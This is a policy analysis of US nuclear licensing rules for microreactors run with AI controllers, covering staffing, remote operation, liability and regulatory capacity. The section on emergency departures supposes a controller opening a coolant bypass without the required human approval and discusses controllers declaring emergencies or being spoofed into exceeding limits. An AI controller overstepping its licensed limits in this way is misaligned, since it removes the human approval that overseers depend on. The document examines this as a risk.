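US law allows the most automation in the case of the mine's signal. A licensed person may reject a demand for power, but so may an automatic control system, or a protection system with tighter limits than those the safety case relies on. For example, if the safety case assumes a scram at 110 per cent power, a limit at 104 per cent could block a rising demand before power reached that level.

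Whether a person or an automatic system makes the decision to refuse, it must also take account of the condition of the equipment. If one of two coolant pumps is waiting for repair, for example, full power might be unsafe even though every reading is normal. An automatic system would therefore need information about the repair as well as the temperatures.

Section 53.740 lets the same control system assess demands and carry them out. With a learned controller, a single error could affect both functions, so a separate protection system with tight limits would be easier to defend.

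It is less clear how the section applies to an AI agent that acts on its own judgement. The restriction on manipulating controls concerns people, and automatic controllers have moved rods in licensed plants for decades, so a learned controller that holds power at a set value is probably no different in law. But if an agent decides to cut power because a bearing sounds wrong, it is not responding to an outside signal, so the change is not load following as Part 53 defines the term. No licensed person has made the decision either. The NRC could treat the agent as automation, which Part 53 defines as a device or system that accomplishes a task, or it could decide that the agent is doing work that belongs to a GLRO, and a developer would want to know which before designing the plant.

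### Which plants could use Part 57

The NRC published its proposal for Part 57 in the Federal Register on 1 May 2026 and took comments until 15 June. The rule would cover microreactors and "other reactors with comparable risk profiles", and it sets no limit on power. A plant would have to meet two entry criteria instead:

- In an accident severe enough to represent a broad range of others, nobody outside the site's controlled area would receive more than 1 rem.
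- No reactor would contain more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium.

The design would also need certain attributes, including negative temperature feedback, rapid shutdown and highly reliable passive removal of decay heat.

To choose the fuel limit, the NRC compared the cores of many reactor designs. Large water-cooled reactors held 71 to 154 tonnes at the start of a fuel cycle, and one large molten-salt design held about 43 tonnes. None of the others held more than 9.3 tonnes. The limit therefore separates large plants from nearly all other designs and would admit reactors considerably bigger than a microreactor.

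The NRC says the fuel limit is meant partly to limit decay heat, but the weight of the fuel is a poor guide to decay heat. Suppose two cores each hold 9 tonnes of fuel, but one produces 15 MW of heat and the other 150 MW. An hour after shutdown, they would release about 0.15 MW and 1.5 MW. Both cores would meet the limit, though the second core's heat would be much harder to lose through the vessel wall. The NRC asked the public whether it should instead limit how fast the core would heat up if no heat could escape. That limit would better reflect whether a plant needs people.

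### When a plant counts as operator-independent

Part 57 would have its own two classes, based on whether anyone must act to keep the dose within 1 rem. In an example with invented figures, the worst accident at a plant would give a neighbour 0.4 rem if an operator closed a vent and 1.6 rem if nobody did. The plant could qualify for Part 57 but would be "operator-dependent" and would need individually licensed operators. If the designers changed the vent to close under its own weight, and the dose stayed at 0.4 rem without anyone acting, the plant would be "operator-independent" and could use GLROs.

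The answer can depend on which type of accident the developer analyses, and the NRC would accept either of two. A maximum hypothetical accident assumes a severe release that is physically possible, however unlikely. A maximum credible accident leaves out physically unrealistic or excessively conservative assumptions, but the developer has to do more analysis to justify leaving them out. The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could therefore have different site boundaries.

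The choice could also affect staffing, because a plant will count as operator-independent if the only accident that needs an operator is one the developer has excluded as not credible. Bye warns that some design assumptions always turn out to be false, and a wrong judgement about credibility would remove individually licensed operators from a plant that might need them. Reviewers could reduce this danger by asking what would happen in the most severe excluded accidents if nobody acted.

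The two kinds of operator would qualify in different ways.

| | Individually licensed operator | GLRO |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The person applies and the NRC decides | Takes effect without an application |
| Training programme | The NRC approves it | The licensee runs it and the NRC can inspect it |
| First examination | The NRC approves the method, may give the exam itself and uses the result to decide on the licence | The NRC approves the method and the licensee gives the exam |
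| Medical examination | Every two years | Not required |
| Names | On each licence | The licensee reports them to the NRC once a year |

For both kinds, the licensee could use a simplified simulator or the plant itself instead of a full copy of the control room. A GLRO can practise an ordinary power change on a real reactor, but cannot safely practise responding to a serious accident there.

The NRC recognises that at some plants "very long periods may elapse" before anyone has to use the reactivity controls. A GLRO would still keep the licence as long as the job might require using them. The plant's licensee would need a programme to maintain and restore proficiency, but could decide much of its content. Skills fade without use, as Bainbridge described, so a sensible programme would include unannounced exercises after long quiet periods.

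### Running the reactor from another site

Part 57 would distinguish remote monitoring from remote operation. *Remote monitoring* means observing plant data from outside the site boundary, possibly over a wireless link. *Remote operation* means commanding and controlling the reactor from outside the boundary. The rule's definition of a control room would include rooms outside the boundary. An applicant would have to describe the design features that allow remote monitoring or operation and submit a plan for carrying it out.

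Operators legally count as remote if they work outside the site boundary, whatever their distance from the reactor. Suppose a control building stands 100 metres from a reactor. Its crew is on site if the developer's accident analysis puts the boundary at 300 metres, but remote if a more detailed analysis shrinks the boundary to 50 metres.

GLROs would need displays that let them judge the plant's condition, and the ability to start a manual shutdown immediately. If no GLRO is on site, the remote centre would have to be able to send at least the shutdown command, which it could not do if it were connected only by a data diode. The rule would thus require a small exception to the plant's network isolation. A shutdown command is the least dangerous one to allow, although someone who forged it could cut off the customer's power.

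The NRC's proposed definition of *autonomous operation* covers plant functions that work without human intervention, external commands or "active control system input". KRUSTY fits that description because temperature feedback alone matched its power to demand. Read literally, the definition arguably excludes the reactors that developers want AI to control, because a learned controller is an active control system. The final rule would be clearer if it stated whether software counts as "active control system input".

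The proposal would permit remote and autonomous operation, but the NRC also asked the public whether it should allow them at plants where an accident would have low consequences, and what further requirements would be needed. The NRC expects both kinds of operation to be "a paradigm shift" for the industry and for itself. Useful answers could specify, for instance, how long a reactor may run after losing contact or how often a licensee must test the shutdown command.

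### One operator and several reactors

A developer who wants one person to supervise ten reactors would justify this in the staffing plan. Human-factors analyses would need to support the plan, the NRC would need to approve it, and it would become part of the operating licence. An operator's individual licence could also cover more than one facility.

Staffing rules greatly affect how many licensed people reactors would need. The NRC based its cost estimate on 2,235 applicants over 40 years. If each applicant had one reactor, all the reactors ran at once, and each had four posts staffed around the clock, they would need about 45,000 licensed people, at five per post. If one post covered ten reactors, they would need about 1,100.

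In the crew tests at Halden and NuScale, no one person handled more than four reactors, so a plan to give one person ten would need new tests. The NRC hopes to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application, so developers would be wise to finish such tests before they apply.

Later plants might not have to repeat the staffing studies. Under Part 57, an applicant could ask the NRC to approve a design together with parts of its operating programmes for use at other sites, and the staffing plan is among the parts that could qualify. The NRC would treat matters resolved in the first case as settled in later ones, so anyone who wanted to dispute the plan would have to do so mainly in the first case. This would reward a developer for doing one thorough study, but any mistake in it would spread to every plant that relied on it. The NRC would therefore need a way to reopen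 the question if the first fleets ran into trouble.

Part 57 partly meets the Breakthrough Institute's condition that a licensee keep showing that operator action is unnecessary. A licensee could not change its staffing plan without a licence amendment. It would also have to report, within eight hours, a serious degradation of a safety barrier or a condition outside the safety analysis that significantly reduced safety. The reporting duty helps only after someone has found the problem. Dust that slowly blocks an air duct at an unattended site may go unnoticed until an inspection, so the inspection schedule matters as much as the size of the crew.

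### Very small crews

Part 57 also deals with the problems of running small, often remote sites. Nuclear workers have to take random drug and alcohol tests, and the NRC would require at least one test a year for every two workers. A staff of six would need at least three tests a year, and colleagues could easily warn each other when one began. The NRC would require licensees with so few workers to pool them with other companies' workers for random selection. Workers at remote sites could give saliva samples while supervised over video.

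Supervisors and colleagues also have to watch for signs that someone is unfit to work. The NRC is concerned that small, isolated groups are prone to groupthink, which can make people reluctant to object to unsafe practices. It suggests having someone outside the group observe by video. Groupthink can also affect technical decisions. Two people who have shared a control room for years may both accept a doubtful explanation for an alarm that an outsider might question.

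Some plants could write their own fitness rules. One way to qualify would be to show that no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could cause a dose above 1 rem. The NRC asked the public how a licensee should determine this. The SL-1 accident is a good test for any proposed method, because the crew was doing routine maintenance and an analyst might well have judged it not credible that someone would lift the central rod to 20 inches.

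### Whether Part 57 is final

Executive Order 14300 set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final version of Part 57. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, but this was a different rule. The NRC appears not to have finalised Part 57 by early December, so developers still have to plan around the May text.

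The rule that the NRC did finalise in October lets developers support a commercial application with analyses and test data from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. This could affect staffing indirectly, because a developer might use a government demonstration as evidence that its reactor stays cool without anyone acting. A loss-of-cooling test after months at full power would support that claim, unlike a zero-power test.

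In July 2026 the NRC also proposed a larger revision, a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described it as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. Because it is only a proposal, the crew sizes in 10 CFR 50.54 remain in force.

### A 5 MW reactor under each set of rules

Suppose a mine wants a 5 MW microreactor. The core holds 3 tonnes of uranium, and the worst accident would give a neighbour a dose of 0.4 rem if nobody acted. Assume the reactor also meets Part 53's five criteria. The developer proposes to supervise it and nine identical reactors from a city 1,000 km away.

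| | 10 CFR 50.54, without exemptions | Part 53, self-reliant | Proposed Part 57, operator-independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew on each shift | Two senior operators and two operators | The GLROs in the approved staffing plan | The GLROs in the approved staffing plan |
| Where they must be | A senior operator in the control room and a licensed person at the controls | § 53.740 names a place only for refuelling | Off site is possible |
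| Who can change the power by hand | An individually licensed operator | A GLRO | A GLRO |
| Automatic response to the mine's signal | Not permitted | Permitted with a safeguard that can refuse | Permitted with a similar safeguard |
| Refuelling | A senior operator supervises | A GLRO supervises in person | A GLRO supervises |

Under the older rule, the reactor would need about 20 licensed people to fill its four posts. Under Part 53 or Part 57, the developer could propose one GLRO for all ten reactors, and the NRC would accept or reject the proposal on the evidence. If the NRC wanted a second person in the room, as the Halden results might suggest, the two posts together would add about $5 per MWh, compared with $100 for a full crew at every reactor.

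Suppose the reactor scrams at 3 a.m. in winter. It cools itself, and nobody has to act to keep it safe. But under Part 57, the licensee would have to notify the NRC within four hours, or within one hour if the event activated the emergency plan. The NRC could also ask the licensee to keep a line open. Someone would have to find out why the reactor scrammed and decide whether it could restart. A GLRO in the city could do much of this, but fixing a jammed valve would still require a technician at the mine.

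People would also have to make routine visits to an unattended site. Many microreactors would use uranium with more uranium-235 than ordinary reactor fuel. If such a plant had no staff on site, the licensee would have to inventory the nuclear material at least every six months, twice as often as usual, to make sure nobody had diverted any.

Security requirements could determine whether the site is really unstaffed, since ten armed responders would cost more than twice as much as the operators. Under Part 57, the developer would assess an attack on the plant and assume that operators could do nothing to limit the damage. If doses off site stayed below 25 rem, the developer might not need a continuing programme of physical protection against sabotage. That limit is 25 times the one for accidents. A community near the mine might reasonably ask why it should accept a higher dose from sabotage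 than from an accident, especially when the developer proposes to leave the site unattended.

### Other countries

Canada's General Nuclear Safety and Control Regulations require a licensee to ensure that enough qualified workers are present to carry on the licensed activity safely, but do not set a number for every reactor. This allows for cases like SLOWPOKE-2, which may run unattended because its hazard is so small.

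In the UK, the company that holds the site licence authorises the people who control its reactors. Condition 12 of the standard nuclear site licence requires the company to use suitably qualified and experienced people for work that may affect safety, and to appoint authorised people to control and supervise operations where appropriate. A generally licensed reactor operator (GLRO) would therefore be less novel there than in the United States. South Korea and China license reactor operators individually, in junior and senior grades, so a developer that relied on GLROs at home could not assume that either country would accept them.

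## Who is accountable when no person is at the controls

Part 53 lets a developer propose one generally licensed reactor operator (GLRO) for ten reactors, with software making most of the decisions. A bad decision by the software would raise four separate legal questions, which can have different answers: who was required to keep the plant safe, who pays for the damage, who may be punished, and who can explain what happened.

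Suppose a microreactor at a mine produces 10 MW of heat and runs under a learned controller that the licensee bought from a software company. A faulty update, combined with a mistake in the safety case, causes a small radioactive release, and 200 people have to leave their homes for a week.

### The licensee's responsibility

The licensee is primarily responsible for the plant's safety, whether a person or software moves the control rods. Article 9 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty on civil nuclear power plants, obliges each country to ensure that "prime responsibility" for a plant's safety rests with the licence holder. The licensee can pay a software company to design, install and update the controller, but cannot transfer this responsibility to the company.

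A licensee may not understand the AI it has bought. A large plant has plenty of engineers who can challenge a supplier, but a microreactor's licensee might have six employees, none of whom could tell a good training run from a bad one. If it also cannot refuse an update or run the plant without the supplier's help, it is accountable for decisions it cannot influence. Before granting a licence, the NRC could check for this by sending the applicant a deliberately flawed update to see whether anyone rejects it, then asking it to run the plant on conventional control for a week.

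### Who pays

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the licensee to have insurance or similar cover that also protects anyone else who may be liable, including suppliers. Lawyers call this economic channelling. A resident could sue the software company, but the licensee's cover would pay.

The main international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the plant's "operator", meaning the company and not the person at the controls, the only party that residents can claim against. Residents don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The company can recover the money only from a supplier whose written contract with it says so, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

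Under either system, the AI supplier would probably pay the 200 residents nothing. This spares the residents from having to prove whether the update, the training data or the licensee's settings caused the release, but it also gives the supplier less reason to prevent mistakes. India tried to make suppliers pay with a 2010 law that let a plant's licensee recover damages from a supplier of defective equipment. Foreign reactor companies largely stayed away until India dropped the provision in December 2025.

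The insurance required for small reactors is modest. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia put it at $2.5 million for a reactor that produces between 1 and 10 MW of heat. Split among 200 residents, that is $12,500 each. Beyond the insured amount, the federal government covers part of the damage and the law caps liability.

The attorneys general argue that power output alone is a poor measure of the risk, because the designs are untested and a manufacturing defect could spread to many sites. They also complain that proposed Part 57 does not explain how the manufacturer, the builder and the licensee would share liability. A software supplier might hold none of the licences, so it could be left out of the arrangement.

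Price-Anderson does not cover damage to the licensee's own plant, so the licensee's contract with the software supplier determines how much the supplier pays. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If a $50 million reactor were destroyed and the controller cost $500,000 a year, the supplier would pay about 1 per cent of the loss. A licensee that wants its supplier to be careful needs a much higher cap, and its property insurer has good reason to insist on one.

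### Who may be punished

The NRC can fine the licensee, order it to shut down the reactor or revoke its licence. It can also act against individuals. Its rule on deliberate misconduct, 10 CFR 50.5, covers suppliers' employees as well as the licensee's, so it would apply to a programmer who knowingly falsified the controller's test results, but not to one who made an honest mistake in the training data.

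Nobody can punish the software. The NRC can have it taken out of service, which protects the public but deters only the company that sold it.

That leaves the people at the plant, who have taken the blame before. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Chernobyl's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years in labour camps. None of the reactor's designers stood trial, although the IAEA's advisers later put more of the blame on the design. At an unattended reactor, the GLRO would be the most visible person left. A GLRO monitoring ten reactors, with two minutes to object, could be held responsible for a choice that a software team made months earlier. A fair investigation would start with what the GLRO could have seen and done in that time.

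### What a personal licence adds

An individually licensed operator has duties to the NRC as well as to an employer. Under Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, operators at today's plants must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. They must also undergo regular medical examinations and retraining, obey limits on alcohol and drugs, and tell the NRC within 30 days of a felony conviction. The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence they need to do the job.

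Operators have a personal reason to resist their managers. Suppose two sensors disagree on the coldest night of the year, and a manager wants to keep the reactor running because the mine it supplies needs heat. An operator who agrees and turns out to be wrong may lose their career. That risk doesn't apply to an automated controller, which will keep the reactor running or shut it down according to thresholds that the licensee probably helped to choose.

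If the NRC approves the threshold for shutting down and the licensee cannot change it alone, software may withstand commercial pressure better than a tired operator would, because a manager cannot intimidate it. However, the threshold only covers disagreements that somebody anticipated.

A GLRO is less independent because the employer runs both the training and the examination. That may be acceptable if a self-reliant plant needs nobody to keep it safe. It matters more when a rule depends on the GLRO's personal judgement, as the rule on emergencies does.

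### Permission to break the rules

A reactor's licence includes binding limits called technical specifications. In an emergency, following them may be the wrong thing to do, so § 53.740(h), as eCFR gives it, allows the licensee to depart from them on four conditions:

1. There is an emergency.
2. The action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety.
3. No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.
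4. A senior operator or GLRO, depending on the type of plant, approves the action before anyone takes it.

Suppose ash from a forest fire is clogging the filters on the air duct that cools the mine's reactor. Opening a bypass would restore airflow, but the technical specifications forbid it while the core is hot. If the GLRO in the city can see the temperatures, they can approve the bypass in a minute. The paragraph does not specify where the GLRO must be, so approval by telephone appears to be enough.

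Suppose the fire has also burned through the data cable and brought down the telephone mast. Nobody can approve the action, so the licensee has no permission to open the bypass. If the software opens it anyway, it may save the core and put the licensee in breach of its licence.

Paragraph (h) is hard to read as allowing software to be the approver, because it lists only people. The paragraph on load following does let an automatic system refuse a demand for power, which suggests that the NRC left software out of paragraph (h) deliberately.

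The NRC could change the rule, and the burning cable is the best argument for doing so. But the usual safety case for an AI controller depends on limits that the controller cannot exceed. If the controller could declare an emergency, it could also decide when those limits stop applying. An intruder could then feed it false readings that indicate an emergency and cause it to exceed the limits.

Settling the matter in advance would be safer. The developer could ask the NRC to write into the licence that the bypass opens automatically above a set temperature, so that no departure from the licence would be necessary. A satellite telephone would help in unforeseen emergencies, as would training one or two of the mine's workers as GLROs. If the NRC did give software some emergency authority, it could limit that authority to shutting down the reactor and adding cooling. Even adding cooling needs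 care, because it can raise reactivity in a reactor that has not shut down.

Such emergencies should be very rare at a self-reliant plant. If one happened, some assumption in the safety case would already have failed. Giving the controller more authority then would be unwise, because it would be facing conditions that its builders did not plan for.

### Explaining a decision afterwards

After the 1985 accident at Davis-Besse, the shift supervisor could explain why he had delayed pumping water through the reactor, and investigators could compare his account with the instrument records. A controller trained by machine learning cannot provide such an account. A language model can produce a fluent explanation, but it may not describe what led to the decision.

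Software does offer something that a witness cannot. If the licensee has kept the exact version of the controller and every reading it received, engineers can run the decision again, then change one reading at a time to see which of them mattered. To make this possible, the record has to include:

- the readings as they reached the controller, which may differ from what the sensors measured;
- the version of the model, its settings and any random numbers it used;
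- each command, and whether the equipment carried it out;
- what the GLRO's screen showed, and when.

A reactor's operating data is easy to store. PUR-1 has about 2,000 signals, and recording each one every second at eight bytes a reading takes 1.4 gigabytes a day, or about 500 gigabytes a year. Protecting the record from tampering and loss is harder. The controller should not be able to edit its own log, and a copy should leave the site continuously through a one-way link in case an accident destroys the original. The software company should not hold the only copy, since the record may contain evidence that the company was at fault.

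Investigators can use a replay to show that the controller would have acted differently if one temperature had read ten degrees higher. To find out why the supplier trained it that way or why the licensee accepted it, they also need the training records, the test results and the names of the people who approved the update.

### Software that changes after licensing

A year after startup, the controller running the mine's reactor may differ from the one the NRC reviewed. At today's plants, 10 CFR 50.59 lets a licensee make some changes without prior NRC approval, but not a change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. An engineer can usually judge that likelihood for a new pump, but a judgment about a retrained network is much harder to defend because nobody can yet reliably estimate how often such a component fails.

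If fixed limits and a separate protection system keep the reactor safe whatever the controller commands, the licensee could reasonably update the controller without asking the NRC. It should still submit any change to the limits to the NRC. If the controller uses a language model that runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier may alter or withdraw the model without asking the licensee, so the licensee would need a frozen copy.

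Trying an update on one reactor before sending it to the others is sensible but proves little. Suppose a fleet has 50 reactors and the first runs for a month without trouble. If nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a 2 per cent chance that the other 49 will all get through the next month without trouble. The licensee could gather more evidence by first running the new version on all 50 reactors without connecting it to the control rods, and comparing its commands with the old version's. This would not show how the new version performs when its own commands affect the reactor, which is the condition under which El-Genk and Schriener's earlier network failed.

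Suppliers of safety-related equipment also have a duty to report. Under Part 21 of the NRC's regulations, they must tell the NRC about any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, and must give first notice within two days of a responsible officer learning of it. But the usual way to make an AI controller acceptable is to show that safety does not depend on it. If that argument succeeds, the controller is probably not safety-related equipment, and its supplier may have no duty to report defects under Part 21. If 50 reactors shared the controller, a fault found at one could still be present at the other 49 weeks later. The NRC could close this gap by making defect reports a licence condition for any controller that several reactors share.

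### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI used as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity or heating as high-risk. Its definition of that term includes components whose failure endangers people or property. An AI system that decides when to scram a reactor would very likely qualify, although the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention reactor control.

A controller that only follows the load is harder to classify. One of the Act's explanatory recitals describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not needed for it to function. A plant cannot function without its power controller, so a supplier could argue that the controller is not a safety component. A regulator could reply that a controller failure might still endanger people.

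The Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs automatically and to let people oversee them effectively during use, including by stopping them. It does not explicitly require the overseer to be on site, so remote supervision might be enough. A reactor run by AI with nobody watching would be hard to reconcile with the oversight requirement.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028. Until then, a European developer has to rely on national nuclear law, which will remain the stricter test even after the duties take effect.

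### Can the regulator keep up?

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each country to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. People disagree about whether the NRC still has enough of these for its workload.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It directs the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and sets an 18-month limit for deciding on an application to build and operate a new reactor. According to the NRC, the order calls for reviews that cover only new risks when the Department of Energy or the military has already tested a design.

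The order has led to many rulemakings at once. In August, state attorneys general (2026) cited a list of 27 that were completed or ongoing. Besides the 553-page licensing overhaul that Patel described, the NRC proposed three related rules within two weeks in July 2026, on radioactive waste, environmental reviews and radiation protection.

Applications could add to the NRC's workload. The agency estimates 2,235 applications over 40 years, or about 56 a year. If each review takes 6 to 12 months, 28 to 56 will be under way at any time. Most applications would repeat an approved design, so they should need much less work than a first application. The NRC has also set up an Office of Advanced Reactors, POWER Magazine reports. But the attorneys general worry that lower fees for advanced-reactor applicants will leave fewer staff to do the reviews.

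Inspections would continue long after the licensing rush. Part 57 would rely on targeted inspections, without the resident inspectors who work at large plants. If two inspectors visited each of 2,235 reactors once a year for three days, the visits would take 13,410 working days, or about 67 full-time inspectors at 200 days each. That number is manageable, but some of the inspectors would have to know how to examine a neural network's training records.

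The NRC is also narrowing the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who reviewed NuScale's three-person crews. According to the NRC's 12 November announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The change takes effect 75 days after publication, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

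NRC Chairman Ho Nieh says the change puts the committee's expertise "where it matters most". The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supports the change, saying it reflects the committee's mission. Much will depend on who decides what is novel. The first AI controller in a commercial reactor would surely count, but a major update to it might not. The fifth controller might not count either, even if it ran a different kind of reactor with fewer people watching.

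### The attorneys general against Part 57

The state attorneys general filed their comments on 15 June 2026. They accept that new reactors need new rules but argue that Part 57 would let companies choose too many of their own standards. The table compares some of their objections with the reasoning in the NRC's proposal.

| Objection | The NRC's reasoning |
|---|---|
| The entry limit of 1 rem is ten times the yearly public limit for normal operation, and federal guidance advises evacuation or shelter from that dose | It is a "figure of merit" for judging designs, not an acceptable dose |
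| A builder could depart from an approved reactor design without a specific safety finding by the Commission | Opponents could contest the change during licensing |
| Plants would have no defined emergency planning zone | Their characteristics make planning for precautionary evacuation unnecessary |
| The NRC has not set safety criteria for remote and autonomous operation | It asked the public whether to allow them and on what terms |

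The attorneys general object to the 1 rem dose limit, but it is much stricter than the NRC's 25 rem accident criterion for large plants. Their stronger objection is that one calculated number would justify removing several safeguards together. Large plants have emergency zones and resident inspectors in addition to the dose criterion.

They also overstate one comparison, saying that a Part 57 reactor could hold 800 to 1,000 times as much uranium as a typical university reactor. By their own figures of 12 to 25 kilograms for a university reactor, the ratio is about 400 to 830, which is still large enough to make experience with university reactors a poor guide.

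The attorneys general fear that a design change would go through on the applicant's own analysis if nobody objected. The NRC would still have to find each plant safe before licensing it, so its staff could question the change. A defect discovered later, in reactors that are already running, is the greater danger. The NRC could order repairs, but the attorneys general point out that the proposal has no procedure for correcting a whole fleet and no duty to tell the affected states, and they ask for both. Shared control software makes their request more urgent, because one bad update could reach every site in a day.

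For remote operation, they endorse recommendations from Connecticut's environment department that remote commands should not be able to bypass fixed safety limits, and that applicants should identify who would travel to the reactor and take over if the link failed. A well-designed plant would already meet the first condition, but the second would require a developer to say how long help would take to reach the mine.

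The states also object to the pace. The NRC allowed 45 days for comments on Part 57. When Connecticut asked for 90, the agency refused within four days. In June, *Response to Your Request for Extension of Comment Period* (Roman, 2026) also refused a campaign group's request for more time, without giving a reason.

The NRC would normally answer detailed comments when it issues the final rule. So far, its officials have defended Part 57 in general terms. Nieh said Part 57 would deploy microreactors "with safety, scale, and speed", as Acharya (2026) reported in *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*. In Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules*, Mike King, the NRC's executive director of operations, justified lighter licensing by citing microreactors' "much lower risk profile for the public".

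Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC received 136 comment submissions on its October rule about government test reactors and responded by clarifying that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. Applicants must also identify differences from the test reactor that could affect safety. A developer whose test reactor had specialists on site would therefore have to explain why the commercial version is safe without them.

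Challenging a particular reactor in court may be harder than challenging the rule. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that only the applicant or someone the NRC has admitted to the licensing case can ask a court to review the decision. Part 57 would settle many design questions when the first reactor of a design is licensed, so a state that receives a later copy may have missed its chance to object to the controller years earlier, in a hearing about a reactor elsewhere.
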